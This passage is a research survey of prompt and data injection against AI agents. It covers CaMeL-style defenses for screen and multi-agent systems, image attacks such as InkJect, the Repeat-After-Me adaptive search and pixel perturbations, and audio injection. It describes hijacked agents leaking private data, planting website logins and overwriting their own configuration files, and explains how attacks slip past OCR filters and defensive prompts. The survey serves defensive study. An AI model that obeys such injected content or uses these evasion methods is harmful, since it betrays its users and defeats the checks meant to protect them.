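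A false invoice total is an example of what *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) calls agent data injection, in which the attacker supplies false data instead of an instruction. Its text attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defense and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies, where forged delimiters still led the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. CaMeL's strictest setting, which also tracks indirect influence such as a value's effect on which branch the code takes, reduced the rate to zero. But the researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark. They also found that CaMeL's code removed the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's output, which let the value bypass the policies.

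Labels can also disappear when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agents that fetched and summarized the records correctly stored this text as data. The summary then became part of the request to a third agent, whose privileged model treated it as coming from its user and added the email to its plan. The same failure could occur if an agent that reads scans passes its transcript to a payment agent as a request.

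The researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents separately. On a benchmark of multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separated messages. The separation made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL suits tools whose effects are clear from their names and arguments. A policy can check the recipient of an email, for example. But an agent that operates a computer issues commands such as "click at this position", and the same click could log in or delete a file. The planner also has to work without access to the screen, although the next step normally depends on what the screen shows.

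In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) addressed the planning problem by having the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The program it writes has a quarantined vision model describe the screen, checks a prediction, such as that a cookie notice is visible, and takes the matching branch. Another query finds the position of a button. These plans contained an average of 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

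The design, which later papers call CaMeL-CUA, retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. That figure covers 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defense, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28.4%. Five attempts might be acceptable for changing a font, but not for making a payment. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

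An attacker still can't add a step to the plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included dismissing such notices. The click led to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code exposed the false notice in static banners but not in interactive ones. Another vision model, used as a check, struggled to tell false notices from real ones, and computed changes to an advertisement's pixels could also deceive it.

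Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, found a more direct weakness. They asked CaMeL-CUA to upvote a particular forum post. The plan was correct, but hostile content on the page made the vision model return the position of another post's downvote button. The attack worked in four of five runs. The agent followed its plan without changing branch and still did something the user had not requested. A fixed plan therefore isn't enough to protect a screen agent if the model that finds the buttons can see the attacker's content.

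Their own system, Secure-CUA, covers the untrusted parts of the screen before the screen reaches the planner or the model that locates buttons. The planner writes a new program for each step, so it can respond to what has changed. To get information from a covered region, the program must specify the question, the type of answer and how to use that answer before an isolated model looks at the region. Free text, such as a customer review, can go into the field the planner has chosen, but neither the planner nor the locating model reads it.

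On 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, Secure-CUA succeeded 53.55% of the time, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the undefended agent. Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without attacks, so the results measure only utility. The argument for its security is a proof that assumes the software has correctly labeled everything an attacker controls. The researchers wrote the labeling rules for the tests by hand.

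Labeling untrusted content is hard to automate. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar system for browsers, in which a quarantined model can answer questions about hidden content only in a fixed type, such as a number. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tested that system's labeling method with two language models choosing what to hide. The method failed to hide 44.1% of the untrusted free text with one model and 36.7% with the other.

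Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, hides all page content by default and reveals only what its rules identify as written by the site's operator. A language model proposes the rules from the accessibility tree, with the names and text removed so that a stranger's words can't influence it. Across 160 labeled screens, no untrusted free text remained visible, but the rules also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the model. An optional shortcut reveals short items such as prices and dates on the grounds that they can't express an instruction, although a price written by a stranger could still be false.

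Before SA-CUA can use a hidden value in an action, it must "endorse" the value. The system uses trusted sources to predict the value without seeing it, and ordinary code then compares the two. For example, if a forum post recommends a software package, the code can check the name against what the planner already knows. This could also catch the false invoice total, but only if a trusted record of the correct amount exists.

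The table shows results with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. The attack column counts a case as lost if any of three runs failed. Neither CaMeL-CUA nor SA-CUA lost a case.

| Tasks | Attack success, undefended | Completed, undefended | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can ignore the injected text | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| The injection poses as a step in the task | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
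| The attacker substitutes a false value | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld, no attack | n/a | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Browsing tasks, no attack | n/a | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

CaMeL-CUA's perfect record is less impressive than it looks because 81.2% of its runs on the tasks with false values achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's. It may often have failed before the attack could matter. Seip and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. But Choudhary and colleagues found similarly low completion rates for CaMeL-CUA, which suggests that planning the whole task before seeing the screen makes the system much less able to complete tasks.

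SA-CUA completes far more ordinary tasks, but still only about half as many as the undefended agent does on OSWorld. Its rules also make some requests impossible. For instance, it can't buy a laptop that meets a certain condition if only the seller's description shows whether the laptop meets it. SA-CUA doesn't protect confidentiality either, so the agent could reveal private information in a public post.

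A strong model may do better without this kind of enforcement, at least against prepared attacks. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder cases on Claude Opus 5 through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its default safety classifiers. No attack succeeded, and the model completed all ten tasks. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in two cases, and both times the model sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten cases can't establish how Opus 5 would fare against an attacker who adapts, but they show that a developer who chooses a guarantee that halves the number of completed tasks might give up work the model could have done safely.

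### Filters that convert images or sound to text

A simpler measure outside the model is to convert an image or recording to text and run an ordinary injection filter on the result. Its value depends on whether the agent's model then receives only the converted text. If so, the model works from the same words as the filter, and any defense built for text can apply. But the conversion may lose a table's layout or misread a digit in an invoice total. It can also make an attack stronger. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B followed far more commands from OCR transcripts than from the original page images.

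If the model receives the original image instead, it may read words that the filter never receives. This is because OCR looks for characters in expected shapes, while a vision-language model can often read faint or distorted words. SecurityWeek reports tests by Cisco in which small pixel changes helped models read text that stayed illegible to people and OCR. After their tests with picture puzzles, NVIDIA's researchers argued for checking what an agent does instead of relying on input filters. Files can create a similar mismatch when the filter and the model use different parsers.

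Speech recognition can add words as well as lose them. tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection in Multimodal Inputs* (2026), a blog post and so weaker evidence, describes altered recordings that sound normal but make a speech recognizer write a phrase the attacker chose. A filter on the transcript could catch that phrase, but a person listening to the recording would not.

In July 2026, the security vendor DeepKeep announced InkJect, an attack on this kind of filter. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes DeepKeep's demonstration, in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. The model consulted a public repository containing an image with hidden instructions. In addition to the page, it built a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker access to the site. The developer received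 the requested page and saw no sign that anything else had changed.

*Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) describes two ways DeepKeep hid instructions in images. White or nearly white text on a white background made the image look empty to a person and to ordinary scanners. Rotated or warped text made OCR return nonsense or nothing, although the model could still read it. DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and says that all four obeyed instructions hidden either way but would have refused them as text.

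These are a vendor's claims about a problem that its products address. Davison reports that success rates varied between models, but neither article gives the rates. Riley Goodside's 2023 image had already used off-white lettering, but the demonstration is still a useful example of the gap between a filter and a model. DeepKeep's comparison with text seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' results. The two could be consistent if DeepKeep's instructions were openly harmful and the models would have refused them as text for that reason, but it's impossible to tell without the success rates.

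Better OCR would narrow the gap but not remove the risk, because a text filter would still have to check even a perfect transcript, and attackers who adapt could still exploit the filter's existing weaknesses.

### Which controls depend on the channel

Whether an outside control is independent of the channel depends on its inputs. A rule that an agent may not delete files, or may send money only to listed suppliers, can be checked from the proposed action alone. When the agent uses structured tools, CaMeL's fixed plan is also independent of the channel, and so are its policies if the software labels content by source and keeps the labels attached.

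Other controls are only partly independent of the channel. CaMeL's plan doesn't change with the channel, but the accuracy of its values does, because a quarantined model may misread a scan that it would have understood as text. On a screen, the design also relies on a model to find the right button unless the software hides hostile content first. Systems that hide content depend on the accessibility tree matching the visible page. Where the tree has gaps, SA-CUA keeps the affected region hidden, which reduces utility instead of security.

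Whether human approval works equally well across channels depends on what the person sees. A payment request that shows the actual account and amount lets the owner compare them with other records. A summary written by the hijacked model, or a request to check a picture whose instructions are invisible, gives much less protection. Seip and colleagues also warn that people who receive many approval requests start approving them without reading.

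Filters that convert an input to text and scan that copy depend entirely on the channel, even though they run outside the model and produce the same kind of text from every source.

A control that applies to every input channel can still be too broad. In the InkJect demonstration, the agent needed permission to edit the website's code, and a rule that let it add an information page could also have let it add a login system. Stopping that attack would have required a narrower permission, such as access to a single file, or a reviewer who compared the finished code with the developer's request.

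## Attackers who adapt to images

Models tend to follow an instruction in an image less often than the same instruction typed as text, but much of the evidence comes from attacks with fixed wording. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues published Repeat-After-Me, the adaptive attack that SecPO later withstood. In their own tests, the attack succeeded at least 47% of the time on every model.

### How the search works and what it achieved

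Chen and colleagues set four conditions that earlier image attacks had rarely met together. First, the user asks a specific question about the image, so the injection must compete with a real task. Second, the attacker can change the image but not the user's message, the system prompt or the tools. Third, the attack must produce a particular harmful result, not just a worse answer. Fourth, the attacker can use the model only through its public interface, without access to its weights. In the main tests, the attacker knows the user's question but doesn't need to know the system prompt or the earlier conversation.

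Each scenario used 100 tasks from DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents. In one scenario, the system prompt contained a fictional person's private details, such as health conditions and financial events, and told the model not to reveal them. The attacker succeeded if the answer contained the targeted detail. In another, the model had a tool it was supposed to call only if the user explicitly asked. The attacker succeeded if the model made a working call with the exact function name and arguments. If the model only described the call or wrote code for it, the attempt failed.

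Earlier attacks with readable words mostly told the model to do a new task. Repeat-After-Me instead specifies output the attacker wants and leaves the user's question in place. The model can then produce that output and still answer the user, which seems easier to achieve than making it abandon the question.

The injected text goes in a single line at the top of the document. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 writes 32 versions of the line, the target model responds to each, and a judge model scores the responses from 1 to 10. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops at the first success or after 50 rounds (1,600 attempts). A library of wordings that worked in earlier cases provides better starting points.

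The table shows how much each part of the method contributed to the tool-call attacks. The last column gives the results of the full search for private data.

| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, output specified | Tool call, with library | Tool call, full search | Private data, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
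| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 75% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 78% | 85% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 41% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 29% | 51% | 85% | 82% |

None of the four earlier methods in the comparison exceeded an 18% success rate on a commercial model. A benchmark with one wording per case would have made Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 look almost immune. Successful attacks on Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds, or more than 500 attempts, while the median for Gemini 3.1 Pro was one round. The library column probably overstates how well a ready-made list would work in new cases, because the researchers built the list partly from these same runs.

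Someone who plants an image on a website usually can't know what the user will ask. To test whether the attack works without that knowledge, Chen and colleagues moved each optimized line to a different document with a different question. The attack succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Lines optimized against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% and 39% of cases on the other two models. These rates are well below the headline figures, but they are high for an attacker who has never queried the target model or never seen the user's question.

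These results show that the gap between text and images isn't enough protection by itself, at least when the image is part of the user's message, as it was here. They don't show that the gap has closed, because the document scenarios had no matching condition in which the attacker made 1,600 attempts with typed text, which might have succeeded even more often.

### An image and a message together

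The third scenario simulated OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, in a public Discord channel. The attacker, another member of the channel, tried to make the assistant overwrite one of its own configuration files. Under OpenClaw's system prompt, the model must not follow instructions in outside content, and the software wraps each stranger's message in another warning. An attempt counted as a success only if the model made the exact call and wrote nothing else, since a stray comment might alert someone in the channel.

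The attack succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro when it used text and an image together, compared with 0% and 32% when it used text alone. The text attacker also searched for 1,600 steps and started from strong injections that imitated earlier turns of the conversation, so lack of effort doesn't explain its lower success rates.

This result doesn't prove that images are more dangerous than text, because the researchers never tested the image alone. In the combined attack, they fixed the text message and searched only over the image. The message made what followed look as if it came from the assistant's owner, and the image supplied the command, which suggests that the attack depended on the combination. Testing the image alone would settle this. If it succeeded 5% of the time on GPT-5.5, for example, nearly all of the combined attack's 90% success rate would come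 from the interaction, whereas a 90% success rate for the image alone would mean that the message added nothing.

An agent that withstood a long search for text attacks failed once the attacker could add an image. A developer who tests text and images separately could miss this. Sansoterra and colleagues exploited a similar weakness by splitting a jailbreak between the image and the message.

An attack can also persist after the image is gone. OpenClaw loads its configuration files into the system prompt each time it starts, so a command from a stranger's image that gets written into those files can return as text with the highest authority. A defense that checks images would not catch it then. Chen and colleagues used one of their images and a text message to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a script.

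### Seven simple defenses

The researchers then took the images they had optimized for tool calls and tried them against seven defenses. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt to call tools only when the user's message asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
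| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging the image again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding an OCR transcript with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding a full OCR transcript between two warnings not to obey it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defense worked well on all three models. The two prompts helped a lot on Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly at all on GPT-5.5, where blurring the image worked best. A developer who chose a defense based on tests on one model could easily choose the wrong one for another.

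In all three OCR defenses, the model still received the original image. Deleting the injection from the transcript left it in the picture, which may be why the filtered transcript alone did little. The full transcript did better even though it still contained the injection. Placing untrusted text between warnings is an old defense against text injection, and here it seems to have weakened an attack in an image. Perhaps the model recognized the words in the picture as the ones it had just been told not to obey, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

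All of these figures probably overstate how well the defenses work. The researchers adapted the attack to the undefended models and did not repeat the search with each defense in place. An attacker who knew that the software halved the resolution could use larger letters, and one who knew the wording of a defensive prompt could word the injection to counter it. SecPO's 0% against the same attack is stronger evidence, because that search targeted the trained model itself. The researchers also reported no utility figures for the defenses, so a prompt that blocks attacks by making the model use tools less often would look as good as one that helps the model distinguish attacks from requests.

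### How legible the words have to be

The line's position and appearance strongly affected the results on two of the three commercial models. When the researchers moved the line from the top of the page to the middle, the success rate of tool-call attacks fell from 47% to 18% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 47% to 0% on GPT-5.5. With letters 8 pixels high, the rate was 7% on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5. When the line almost blended into the page, the rate was zero on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less sensitive, at 76% with the small letters and 77% with the faint line.

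A person looking at the document would therefore have a fair chance of noticing a line that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but could miss one that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is only a rough guide, because the main search used full-contrast text in the top position, and a search designed for faint or badly placed text might do better.

*Reading Between the Pixels*, by Balakrishnan and colleagues, measured the effect of legibility more systematically. They rendered their 1,000 jailbreak prompts as images at twelve font sizes and with various distortions. The user's message told the model to follow the instructions in the image, so the experiment tested whether models could read the prompts and would refuse them, not whether they would follow instructions from a third party.

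At 6 pixels, success rates ranged from 0.3% on GPT-4o to 24% on Qwen3-VL-4B. They rose steeply up to about 10 pixels and then leveled off. Heavy blur cut the rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 18.0% to 0.7% and on Mistral Large 3 from 74.5% to 26.7%. Rotating the image by 30 degrees roughly halved the rate on Mistral Large 3 but made no difference on GPT-4o.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict these differences without querying the target model. They used embedding models, which turn text and images into vectors that should be close together when the content is similar. For a prompt $p$ and its picture $I$, they computed

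$$d(p, I) = \left\lVert \frac{E_{\text{image}}(I)}{\lVert E_{\text{image}}(I) \rVert} - \frac{E_{\text{text}}(p)}{\lVert E_{\text{text}}(p) \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Each $E$ function produces a vector, and dividing the vector by its length leaves only its direction. The distance $d$ is zero if the two vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are at right angles. Attacks tended to succeed more often at font sizes where the average distance between picture and text was smaller. Across the twelve font sizes, the correlation between average distance and success rate was between −0.71 and −0.93, depending on the embedding model and the target.

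Most of that relationship seems to come from text going from unreadable to readable. With one of the embedding models, the average distance fell from 1.265 at 6 pixels to 1.192 at 10 pixels and 1.090 at 28 pixels. The success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 1.2% at 6 pixels to 21.6% at 10 pixels, then fell to 18.0% at 28 pixels, even though the distance kept falling. One type of jailbreak had the smallest average distance but never succeeded as an image on GPT-4o. Distance is useful for judging whether a model can read the words, but it doesn't reliably predict what the model will do after reading them.

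Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest flagging risky images by embedding similarity, which takes little computation. But a legible invoice will also be close to its own text, so a defender would have to compare incoming images with known injections, and an attacker can write new ones. The same group showed in a later experiment that attackers can use the measure too.

### Readable words and computed pixels

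An image can also carry an attack without any readable words. In a pixel perturbation, the attacker computes many small changes to the image that push the model toward a chosen response. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this with early open models.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, describe a recent version called CrossMPI. In one test, the user asks whether a photograph shows any cutlery. The altered photograph should make the model answer as if the user had asked it to name the animal in a picture of a sheep. Leaving out some details, the attack looks for the altered image $v'$ that minimizes

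$$-\log P(y_t \mid p, v') + \alpha \sum_{l} \big\lVert H_l(p, v') - H_l(p_t, v_t) \big\rVert^2 + \beta F$$

The first term makes the attacker's answer $y_t$ more likely in response to the user's prompt $p$. In the second, $H_l$ is the model's activation at layer $l$, and $(p_t, v_t)$ is the question about the animal together with the picture of the sheep. This term makes the model's internal state resemble the state that question and picture would produce. The attack applies it to three middle layers, where the model combines the image with the prompt. $F$ penalizes fine-grained noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each part. The attack limits its changes to the image to about 6% of the brightness range at a typical pixel.

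The calculation requires a model's weights. The attack succeeded 99.24% of the time on the source models, meaning those whose weights were used. It averaged 66.36% on other open models, but that figure uses the best source model for each target, and a real attacker would not know which to choose. Most of the targets were older models with similar designs. The rate on the more recent Qwen2.5-VL was between 13% and 29%, even when Yang and colleagues computed the changes on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL.

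The goal was also much easier to achieve than triggering a tool call. On one set of images, a competing attack that altered the photograph to look more like a cat succeeded on Qwen2.5-VL 56% of the time, about twice as often as CrossMPI. Some successes on this test may therefore come from the model misperceiving the picture rather than from a change in the task it was following.

Yang and colleagues tested no commercial models, but Chen and colleagues tried three other attacks based on computed pixels. Two never succeeded on any of the six models, even though one of these attacks used three open models at once and could alter the image without limit. The third had a success rate of at most 10% for tool calls and 1% for private data. One possible reason is that a language model can produce so many different outputs. Fooling an image classifier means moving it from one of perhaps a thousand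 labels to another. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce $10^{100}$ different sequences of 20 tokens. A tool call has to match one of these sequences almost exactly, so small differences between models could make the attack fail.

Ordinary image processing also works better against computed pixel changes than against large lettering. JPEG compression reduced CrossMPI's success rate from 100% to 12.8% on one of its source models. A majority vote over five copies of the image, each with a random fifth of the pixels blacked out, reduced it to zero. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Repeat-After-Me still succeeded 21% to 65% of the time under stronger compression. The two sets of tests used different models and goals, but the contrast makes sense because compression discards fine detail that a perturbation needs and large letters don't.

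So readable words are currently the more practical attack on commercial models. Open models are more exposed because anyone can download their weights and compute the changes directly. SecPO's Qwen model is exposed in this way, and its image tests used only readable words.

Pixel changes can still help an attacker when the image already contains words. In a later experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues took images of jailbreak prompts whose text was too small, blurred or rotated to work, and altered the pixels so that each image's embedding moved closer to that of its text. They computed the changes using four embedding models, without access to the target models. Success rates rose from 0% to as much as 28% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16% on GPT-4o. Each test used only 50 prompts, chosen because they worked on both models as text and failed on both as degraded images.

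The alterations apparently made the images easier for models to read and, in one case, also reduced refusals. With heavy blur, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned an empty answer to 39 of the 50 images before the change and to 14 after it. With rotated text, its refusals also fell, from 27 to 19. But models didn't always follow text they could read. On GPT-4o with 6-pixel letters, reading failures dropped from 35 to 10, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one more attack succeeded. An injection with a harmless-looking request would not meet those refusals. The altered images remained hard for a person to read, so they could also pass an OCR filter, although the researchers report no OCR test.

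### Agents that use a screen

Documents are a relatively simple case, because the agent only has to answer a question. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested agents that click, type and open files. They built 306 test pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. Pop-ups, messages or emails on these pages contain instructions to do things like upload a private file or delete data. Three language models judged each run by majority vote.

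When Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 operated a whole computer through screenshots, they carried out up to 51% of the attacks on any one platform. Agents limited to a browser were more vulnerable, and one running Claude Sonnet 3.7 carried out every attack on a copy of Amazon. Adding a defensive system prompt lowered some attack success rates and raised others.

These browser figures can't show how dangerous the image channel is, because the browser agents could also read the injected words in the page's HTML. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, carried out between 42% and 83% of the attacks, depending on the platform. Comparing browser agents with computer agents doesn't isolate the effect of images either. On the Amazon copy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 carried out 32% of attacks as a computer agent and 100% as a browser agent, but on Messenger it carried out 46% as a computer agent and 17% as a browser agent.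 The computer agent also differed from the browser agent in having Anthropic's built-in defenses and a different set of tasks.

The user's task had a clearer effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when Cao and colleagues asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17% when they asked it to summarize them. Replying already involves sending a message, so an injected request to send something fits the task. A test that only asks for summaries could make an agent look much safer than it would be in real use.

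Newer models resist this style of attack better. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, which used different tasks, plain instructions modeled on VPI-Bench's examples produced the attacker's tool call in 0% of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 9% on GPT-5.5. The later rise to 47% on both models suggests that a low score on an old set of injections is weak evidence of how a model would fare against an adaptive attacker.

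Developers also test their own, more recent models, sometimes with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The reported rates are lower than that, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others.

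Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, improved over Opus 4.8 most in its resistance to injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But the strength of such a test depends on the attacker. The attacker Anthropic used to test its Chrome extension tries and combines techniques already known to work, whereas Repeat-After-Me writes new wordings in response to the model's answers.

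OpenAI's figures are averages over many kinds of content, so they can hide a high success rate for one kind, such as images. According to TechRepublic, indirect injections against the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time in tests that covered several environments. If a tenth of the tests used images, and attacks succeeded in 30% of those tests and 0.9% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 3.8%. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions further tests in browsing and computer environments.

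Anthropic groups its results against adaptive attackers by what the agent is doing (coding, computer use or browser use), so they don't separate injections in screenshots from injections in text. A browser agent may read the page's code, look at a screenshot or do both, so a low attack success rate for browser use could come from strong resistance in both channels or from attacks that mostly used one. Chen and colleagues' document tests of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isolate the image, but the model was answering questions, not operating a screen. These tests also predate any published Repeat-After-Me result for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the 47% for those models' predecessors may not apply to either.

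## Whether the findings for images hold for sound

Recordings can reach an agent in much the same ways as images. The model can process a voice message directly, as it would a screenshot, or receive a transcript, as it would the output of OCR. But a voice agent also has a microphone, which picks up the user, other people and any nearby loudspeaker at once. The user's request and the attacker's instruction may therefore both be speech in the same recording, whereas in most of the image tests the request was text and the instruction was in a picture.

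An attacker can also hide an instruction from listeners by altering the sound itself, as a pixel perturbation hides one in an image. The table shows which text defenses can act in each case, but not how well they work.

| Defense | Model processes speech directly | Model receives only a transcript | Altered sound, processed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spotlighting (marking or encoding untrusted text) | No | Yes | No |
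| Text filter | Only on a separate transcript | Yes | Only if a transcript contains the instruction |
| Boundary trained on text | Only if it carries over | Yes, if the software labels the transcript as untrusted | Only if it carries over |
| Limits on the agent's actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Attackers can also target speech recognizers with altered audio. *GhostPrefix* (2026) studies such attacks on the recognizers that supply text to note-taking agents and meeting summarizers. In these systems, a text filter can still check the transcript.

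Some models that process speech directly behave much as if they had received a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that Ultravox behaved almost indistinguishably from a system that transcribes speech and passes the text to the same language model, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently. If the similarity extends to injections, a defense trained on text should carry over better to Ultravox than to Qwen2-Audio.

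### Reading untrusted text aloud

Zhang and colleagues, who designed Pictionary, also tried a version that turns untrusted text into speech. They ran the documents in their DirectInject benchmark through a text-to-speech program and gave the models the recordings without transcripts. The user's request stayed in text, and the attacks used the same fixed templates as in the image test.

| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, speech | Correct answers under attack, text | Correct answers under attack, speech |
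|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio-Mini | 27.3% | 1.3% | 100% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 50.5% | 15.8% | 82.1% | 93.4% |

Speech made the attacks much less successful on both models, as images did. The apparent gain in correct answers on Qwen is probably not real, because its provider rejected the text version of one of the seven attack templates before it reached the model. If the researchers counted those rejections as failed attacks and wrong answers, about 59% of the text attacks that reached the model succeeded, and the model answered correctly about 96% of the time.

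The researchers call this a proof of concept, and they did not test attackers who adapt to speech. That omission matters because, on the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini resisted every fixed attack in image form, but automated attackers that adapted to the model succeeded in 17.8% of cases. In the speech test, the defender's program chose the voice, whereas an attacker who sends a recording controls the voice, speed and tone.

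Chen and Ghadiyaram tested four models with false statements, instead of commands, placed in the text prompt, shown on screen or spoken. The most effective channel varied between models, but speech was the least effective on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. When asked what a video showed, that model gave the attacker's answer 58.7% of the time if the statement was in the text prompt, 50.3% if it was on screen and 24.3% if it was spoken. The order was the same for questions about the video's sound.

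But speech can also be more persuasive than text. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested whether audio models would change their answers to please a user who pushed a wrong one. On a set of math problems, Qwen2-Audio's susceptibility score rose from 40.5 when the misleading prompt was text to 79.6 when it was speech, and GPT-4o-Mini's rose from 2.2 to 14.4. The question was also spoken, so the spoken prompt may have seemed more like part of the user's request. Pictionary, by contrast, separates the untrusted content from the user's text.

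### When speech and text disagree

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, measured the preference for text more directly. Each of 57,602 tests paired a recording with a transcript in which one detail was wrong, such as "five cats" instead of "three cats". The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard. The main measure is the text dominance ratio,

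$$\text{TDR} = \frac{n_{\text{text}}}{n_{\text{text}} + n_{\text{audio}}}$$

where $n_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{audio}}$ count the answers that followed the transcript and the recording. A model that obeyed the prompt every time would score zero.

Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong transcript 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. When Billa replaced the recording with a transcript of it, so that each model had to choose between two texts under the same kind of warning, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference, at least for that model.

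The effect varied with the language and the prompt. Gemini followed the wrong text in 8.1% of English cases and 31.8% of Chinese ones. In a test on English and Japanese, telling Gemini that someone had deliberately corrupted the transcript lowered the rate from 19.0% to 3.8%, but making it transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33%.

Billa also fine-tuned Ultravox on such conflicts. Training only the layer that connects sound to the language model made Ultravox follow text more often, while training the language model made it follow text less often. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on instructions shown in images without changing the image encoder, and this still changed how the models responded to images. Both results suggest that the preference for text lies largely in the language model.

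These experiments concern conflicting facts, not commands, and the models are old. A model could believe a transcript over a recording without being any more willing to obey an instruction in the transcript. But the preference for text could be a problem for voice agents. An agent that takes spoken requests and reads web pages as text reverses Pictionary's arrangement, so a web page might override the user more easily, though none of these experiments tests that.

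### What a transcript leaves out

Transcribing speech first allows the use of every text defense, but a plain transcript doesn't show who spoke. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, simulated a household robot that receives transcripts of nearby speech. The attacker tried to stop the robot with short false safety warnings, such as a report that its motor was overheating. The researchers tested four vision-language models with seven system prompts.

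With a prompt that treated the audio as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot 67.6% of the time on average. Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable reduced this to 11.7%, but every model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the attacks stopped the robot completely in only 10% of cases, but they still often made it acknowledge the warning and wait instead of continuing its task.

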